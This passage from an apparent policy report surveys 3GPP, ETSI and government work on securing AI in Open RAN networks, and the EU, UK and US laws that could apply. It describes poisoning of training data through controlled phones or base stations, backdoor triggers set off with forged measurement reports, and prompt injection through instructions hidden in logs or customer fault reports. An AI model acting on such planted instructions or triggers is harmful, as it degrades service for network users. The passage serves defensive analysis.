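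The privacy issue arises because the models use phones' locations, past movements and predicted movements. The base stations label this data with temporary identifiers. SA3 had not decided whether the data needed extra protection, and was waiting for the group that designs the RAN to settle which data the base stations would exchange. According to the draft, the data also stays inside the 3GPP network and doesn't go to third parties. That reassurance doesn't apply to an operator with a near-real-time RIC, which passes similar data over E2 to xApps that other companies wrote.

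The draft describes how an attacker could poison a model's training data. Phones and base stations supply this data, so an attacker who controls some of them has a "potential control knob" for energy use, load and handovers, and could cause an outage or poor service. Yet the draft lists the security requirements as "N/A". SA3's reason is that 3GPP standardises a model's inputs and outputs but not the model itself. The effect of poisoning depends on the algorithm, so the draft leaves countermeasures to whoever builds the product.

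That reasoning is only partly convincing, because some safeguards work with any algorithm. 3GPP could have required a base station to record where each training sample came from, or to keep the last good version of a model.

SA3 also seems to have been unsure how much knowledge to assume the attacker has. An edit in the November draft changed the attacker from "black box" to "grey box", meaning one with partial knowledge, but the next sentence still describes an attacker who doesn't know what the network uses AI for. According to the draft, attackers may also be unable to tell whether their attack is working. The *Rogue Cell* experiment suggests that a dishonest base station can tell, by counting the phones it gains.

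#### Whether binding rules followed

The November draft has headings for solutions and conclusions but no text under them. By May 2023, the cover sheet in 3GPP's *Presentation of Report to TSG* (2023) listed no outstanding or contentious issues, and 3GPP uploaded the final version, 18.0.0, in June.

A 3GPP technical report can't contain binding requirements, which have to appear in a technical specification. In April 2024, 3GPP's catalogue listed no specification derived from the report. An inventory of AI work by 3GPP (2025) lists several SA3 items, but all of them concern the core network. 3GPP therefore appears not to require vendors that build AI into base stations to protect that AI against poisoning.

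### 3GPP's later work

SA3 moved on to the core network, where a function called NWDAF analyses data from across the network and trains models on it. After a first round of specifications in Release 18, SA3 began a further study for Release 19, which was in draft in April 2024 (3GPP, 2024). Work on binding specifications followed, and a second phase began in Release 20 with 3GPP's *Study on Security for Core Network Enhanced Support for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025).

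Much of the core-network work concerns access. Sarikaya and Schott (2025), in *Security and Privacy Implications of 3GPP AI/ML Services for 6G*, describe an outside application that asks the network which phones could take part in federated learning. The answer can reveal where people are. In one solution, the application presents an OAuth 2.0 token, as an xApp does on a RIC, and the network checks the subscriber's privacy settings before it answers. Sarikaya and Schott note that a 3GPP study of AI services offered solutions to only one of many such issues.

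They also warn that the signalling messages in which phones report measurements are unprotected over the air, though this overstates the problem. A 5G base station switches on integrity protection soon after a phone connects, so only the first few messages go without it. The protection stops a stranger from altering a report, but the phone's owner can still send a false one.

User consent for collecting phone data to train models on the network side is also unsettled. SA3 reached no consensus on it at its February 2026 meeting, according to the meeting record (3GPP, 2026).

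#### The 6G security study

SA3 will base its 6G rules on 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2026). The February 2026 draft divides the work into seven areas, none of which is about AI: overall architecture, the RAN, the link between phone and core network, the core network, subscriber authentication, access for outside applications, and data collection for security monitoring.

Fourteen organisations, including Nokia, Ericsson, Huawei, ZTE and China Mobile, had asked for an AI area at that month's meeting. Their proposal, 3GPP's *SA#NEW- AI Security* (2026), would have covered the security and privacy of AI mechanisms in the 6G architecture and in its support for applications. It included no threats and left the list of key issues blank. The draft that SA3 issued after the meeting doesn't include the area.

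SA3 will probably take up AI security in some form, because rival vendors support it. In *Designing 6G security* (April 2026), Ericsson expects SA3 to write standards both for securing AI and for using AI in security, and to follow 3GPP's other AI studies closely. That could mean a long wait, because 3GPP hasn't agreed where AI belongs in the 6G core. ABI Research's *3GPP Formalizes Two Competing Architectural Directions for AI in the 6G Core* describes two designs that advanced in May 2026. In one of them, agents inside the core receive a request from a user or an application and call existing network functions as tools. GSMA slides from July 2026 list three competing positions. The security rules will depend on what 3GPP chooses, since an agent that can command the core needs much tighter limits than a model that only makes predictions.

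In the RAN area, SA3 is studying MAC control elements, short control messages that phones and base stations exchange in a low layer of the radio protocol. This work isn't about AI, but it could help xApps. 5G neither encrypts these messages nor protects their integrity. They carry reports of how much data a phone is waiting to send and of its power headroom, which was part of the plausible trigger in the MalO-RAN backdoor experiment. If 6G protects these messages, an attacker with a transmitter could no longer set off such a trigger by forging another phone's report, but could still use their own phones.

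### ETSI's guidance on AI in telecoms

ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025), numbered TR 104 051, goes through the uses of AI in a mobile network and names likely attacks on each. It doesn't mention O-RAN or RICs, but two of its cases describe what an xApp does:

- **Handovers:** An attacker makes small changes to the measurements over time, so the model sends phones to worse cells.
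- **Load balancing:** An attacker poisons the training data with a trigger that later makes the model overload certain cells.

ETSI recommends robust training and combining several models against both attacks. These are reasonable defenses against small changes to measurements, although the interference in the experiments described earlier defeated even thorough adversarial training. They are less suited to the second attack because the altered inputs used in robust training probably wouldn't include the trigger.

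ETSI discusses language models more than WG11 does in its list of AI threats. It warns that instructions hidden in a log can reach a model that reads it, and that systems for sorting customers' fault reports are at high risk of prompt injection. In networks that repair themselves, poisoned training data could lead a model to propose a fix that works but leaves a security hole open, so ETSI suggests running the generated code in isolation first.

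For fault reports, ETSI expects that cleaning the text and having the model base its answers on approved documents will "largely mitigate" the risks. That seems too optimistic, since the model still has to read the customer's text.

ETSI also looks at how an operator could send a model to phones, which O-RAN's rules for controllers don't cover. The network's signalling channel protects the model well and stays under the operator's control, but a large model could crowd out the signalling that phones need. The ordinary data channel has room for large models, but a company could use it to send phones an encrypted handover model that the operator can't inspect, and customers would blame the operator for any dropped calls. ETSI's third option is to set up the keys over the signalling channel and send the model over the data channel.

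The core network's analytics function, NWDAF, could help detect an attack on a RIC. ETSI notes that it can flag phones that appear in unexpected places, switch repeatedly between cells or request service too often. An operator could use those warnings to exclude suspicious phones' measurements from training data, provided that the attacker's phones behave strangely enough to be flagged.

TR 104 051 is informative, so a product can't conform to it or fail it. The same is true of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024), a more general catalogue of defences against poisoning and other attacks.

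### ETSI's baseline for AI systems

ETSI went further in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (TS 104 223, 2025), which it has since turned into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The specification builds on a voluntary code of practice from the British government and sets out 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. It assigns duties to developers, the organisations that operate the system and those who look after its data.

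Several of these duties would fill gaps in the O-RAN rules.

| Gap in the O-RAN rules | What ETSI's baseline adds |
|---|---|
| The software bill of materials needn't mention training data | Developers document the sources of training data, including feedback from operation |
| A supplier's signature doesn't cover a model that someone else retrains | Developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again |
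| No alarm covers a model whose decisions get worse | Operators monitor outputs for drift, poisoning and other unexpected behaviour |
| WG11 gives nobody the job of checking training data | Named roles share responsibility for data, models and testing |

The baseline applies to AI systems in general, so it doesn't cover radio measurements or a 10-millisecond control loop. Like WG11's AI requirements, it sets no minimum standard for robustness. A vendor would still have to keep test records that a buyer could ask to see, which is more than ETSI's edition of the O-RAN requirements demands.

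The baseline does not bind a controller by itself, because European Standards are voluntary. A standard gains legal weight under the AI Act when the European Commission lists it as a harmonised standard. A company that follows it is then presumed to meet the matching legal duty. The Commission assigned the writing of those standards to two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC. For now, an operator that wants the baseline to apply to an xApp has to put it in the contract.

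### What governments found

Between 2021 and 2023, several governments assessed the security of open radio networks. They used very different methods, which explains much of the difference in their findings.

| Assessment | Method | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Open RAN Risk Analysis* (2021), for Germany's BSI | Researchers rated the risk at each interface and component, in a best and a worst case | Medium to high risks in many places |
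| *Report on the Cybersecurity of Open RAN* (2022), by EU authorities | National experts compared risks and benefits | Open RAN adds to several risks, especially in the short term |
| *Open Radio Access Network Security Considerations* (2022), by the NSA and CISA | A panel from government and industry reviewed the architecture | New concerns exist, but many are common to all cloud-based networks |
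| Report on O-RAN's challenges (2022), by the US communications council CSRIC | An advisory group of companies and agencies reviewed obstacles to adoption | Good security practice can manage the risks |
| *Open RAN Security Report* (2023), by the Quad countries | Analysts compared the threats to open and traditional networks | 4% of the threats are unique to Open RAN |

#### The German and EU assessments

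In the German study, the Barkhausen Institut and partners assessed how much harm each kind of attacker could do to subscribers, the operator and the state. Because the O-RAN specifications made many protections optional at the time, the researchers considered a worst case with none of the optional protections switched on and a best case with all of them on. They concluded that the specifications didn't follow security by design.

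This method measures the text of a specification, and that text has changed a great deal since the study came out. WG11 had not yet written most of the rules on certificates, tokens and packages described earlier, and its first AI requirements came about three years later. The method is still useful because many current rules only require a product to support a protection. An operator could repeat the two cases for its own RIC to find out how much depends on its settings.

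The EU report came from the NIS Cooperation Group, in which national cybersecurity authorities work with the Commission and ENISA. The group saw advantages in a wider choice of suppliers and in interfaces that outsiders can examine. It was concerned about a larger attack surface, more chances of misconfiguration, and possible harm to other network functions that share the same cloud. It recommended that governments use their powers to examine plans for large-scale deployment, and that they consider the risk posed by integrators and cloud companies as well as equipment vendors.

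#### The American and Quad assessments

The NSA and CISA paper, from a joint panel of government and industry, singled out multi-vendor management, the Open Fronthaul, and xApps and rApps as security concerns. It treated cloud software, containers and denial-of-service attacks as problems common to all modern networks. CSRIC, which advises the US communications regulator, recommended building O-RAN networks on zero trust and digitally signing their software. Neither group carried out attacks on a working controller.

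A report by the Quad, a partnership of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, concluded that Open RAN doesn't fundamentally change the risks of a mobile network, since only 4% of the threats were unique to it. Supporters of Open RAN quote this figure more than any other, but the report left the poisoning of AI models as an open challenge.

The 4% figure is easy to misread because it counts threats without weighing them. On the report's list, 4% would be six or seven entries, and the duplicates mentioned earlier also affect the share. More importantly, a threat that both kinds of network face can still be worse in one of them. Suppose there are 100 threats, each with a severity of 3, and 96 are common to both. If open interfaces raised the likelihood of 20 common threats from 1 to 2, WG11's formula would double their scores:

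3 × 1 = 3 (Medium) becomes 3 × 2 = 6 (High)

The share of unique threats would still be 4%, so the Quad and the EU group could both be right. The Quad counted new kinds of attack, while the EU group asked whether existing attacks would become easier.

### Do open interfaces raise or lower risk?

Those who argue about Open RAN security usually have a stake in the outcome. In *Security Considerations of Open RAN* (2020), Ericsson argued that extra interfaces, third-party apps and looser ties between hardware and software give attackers more ways in. Ericsson was and remains one of the largest sellers of integrated base stations. It has since begun supplying open platforms too, including the one that runs AT&T's third-party rApp.

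Operators and newer vendors reply that anyone can inspect an open interface, that an operator can replace one weak component without replacing the rest, and that secrecy only hides flaws. Operators also get better prices when more companies compete, and newer vendors can't sell individual components if incumbents keep their interfaces closed.

Governments also have interests in Open RAN. The United States has no large maker of complete base stations and wants alternatives to Huawei and ZTE. Japan is home to NEC, Fujitsu and Rakuten, which all sell open equipment. The EU is home to Ericsson and Nokia, although several of its largest operators back Open RAN. These interests are a reason to prefer measurements to position papers, though they don't make anyone's arguments wrong.

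The measurements so far support the view that openness adds some risks but not others, which is a narrower claim than either side makes. The attacks described earlier on the shared database and on xApp isolation are possible because a RIC runs apps from several companies on one platform. An integrated base station has no such apps, so openness adds these risks. Evasion through phones' behaviour works against any model that reads phones' measurements, even if the interface is closed. A closed system may even be harder to defend against evasion, because the operator can't add its own detector or swap the model.

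An operator could end up safer with an open system than with a sealed product if it has the staff to audit its permissions, compare data from different cells and replace weak xApps. It would probably be worse off if it installed the same parts with default settings.

### Legal duties in the EU

Three EU laws could apply to a controller.

| Law | Who has duties | Start date | Names attacks on AI? |
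|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Mainly the provider of the AI system | December 2, 2027 for critical infrastructure, August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU | September 11, 2026 for reporting, December 11, 2027 for the rest | No |
| NIS2 Directive | The operator | October 2024, through national laws | No |

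#### When a controller could be high-risk under the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI intended as a "safety component" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Public mobile networks can be part of that infrastructure, so whether an AI-driven radio access network controller is high-risk depends on what counts as a safety component.

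The Act's definition covers a component that has a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, are narrower for critical infrastructure. They describe systems that directly protect people or the physical infrastructure but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre. They exclude components used solely for cybersecurity.

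| AI system | Probably a safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire detection in the data centre that hosts the RIC | Yes | It directly protects people and equipment |
| rApp that switches cells off to save power | Arguable | A failure could leave people unable to call an ambulance |
| xApp that balances load between cells | Probably not | A failure usually means slower service |
| Detector for false measurements | No | It serves only cybersecurity |

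Most xApps and rApps are therefore likely to fall outside the high-risk category. The power-saving rApp is the hardest to classify. Its purpose is to save energy, which suggests it does not fit the recitals' description, but the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people. A provider could argue that neighbouring cells and other operators' networks would still carry emergency calls if it failed, though this argument is weaker in a rural valley with one mast.

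If a controller's AI counted as high-risk, Article 15 would matter most. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, as can happen when a traffic-steering model learns from its own handovers. These duties largely overlap with WG11's AI requirements and, unlike them, are legally binding, but neither set specifies numerical limits.

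The Act also partly settles who is responsible for a retrained model. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Changes that the original provider planned for in its first assessment don't count as substantial. The vendor would therefore remain responsible for monthly retraining within limits it had set in advance, but an operator that went beyond those limits could become the provider.

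For critical infrastructure, the provider checks its own compliance. No outside laboratory would have to test the model, so the result would depend heavily on how seriously the provider chose the attacks to test it against.

#### The postponement

These duties were to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, including critical infrastructure, so it is the relevant date for most controllers. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. It could apply to AI in a base station, which counts as radio equipment, but only if the AI is a safety component and the equipment needs an outside assessment.

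The 16-month delay could have a much longer effect, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An operator that installs a controller in 2027 could run it for years without these duties, although regular changes to the controller's models might eventually bring it under the Act.

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

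The Cyber Resilience Act reaches far more controllers because it doesn't depend on how risky the AI is. It covers nearly all software and hardware sold in the EU that can connect to a network, including a RIC platform, an SMO or an xApp. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must:

- deliver products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings;
- protect the integrity of data, commands, programs and configuration;
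- check the components they take from other companies;
- keep a software bill of materials that covers at least the top level of components;
- provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

These duties would turn several O-RAN rules, such as the one requiring secure defaults, from contract terms into legal obligations. Researchers found insecure defaults in the open-source RIC, and a company selling a product based on that code would be responsible for fixing them.

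Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an attacker exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to give an early warning within 24 hours and details within 72 hours. This reporting duty also applies to products sold before that date.

This law is hard to apply to models. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include a backdoor and perhaps a model's sensitivity to small input changes. If that sensitivity counts, hardly any xApp that uses a neural network could be free of known exploitable vulnerabilities. Regulators will probably treat a known backdoor trigger as a vulnerability and general sensitivity as a risk that the manufacturer has to assess. The bill of materials, like the O-RAN version, doesn't have to list training data.

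Software that an operator writes only for its own network isn't on the market, so the Act doesn't cover it. In Europe, the North American operator that wanted to write its own rApps would have no duties under the Act for those rApps, but a vendor selling the same software would.

#### NIS2

NIS2 fills some of that gap because it applies to the operator, whoever wrote the software. Operators of public mobile networks must manage the risks to their systems, including risks from suppliers, and their senior managers must approve and oversee the measures. Fines for large operators can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

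The directive requires measures that are appropriate to the risk and reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't mention poisoning, evasion or any other attack on AI. Given recent experiments, an operator that let an untested rApp switch off cells across a city would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. A national regulator could reject that argument without any new AI rule, but it would have to judge each case without a technical standard.

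An operator must also report a significant incident, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This works for an outage, but the operator might never recognize a backdoor as an incident if it gives one company's customers slightly worse service.

### Rules in the UK and the United States

Britain's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 puts a similar duty on operators, and its regulations go into more technical detail than NIS2. They impose stricter controls on the parts of a network that oversee and control its critical functions. An SMO such as the one VodafoneThree is installing would probably count. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine an operator up to 10% of its turnover. The rules cover access, monitoring and suppliers, but like NIS2 they don't specify a test for AI models.

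In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that an existing wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It withdrew the ruling that November. NIST's draft profile for federal agencies is guidance, but an agency could write it into a purchase contract.
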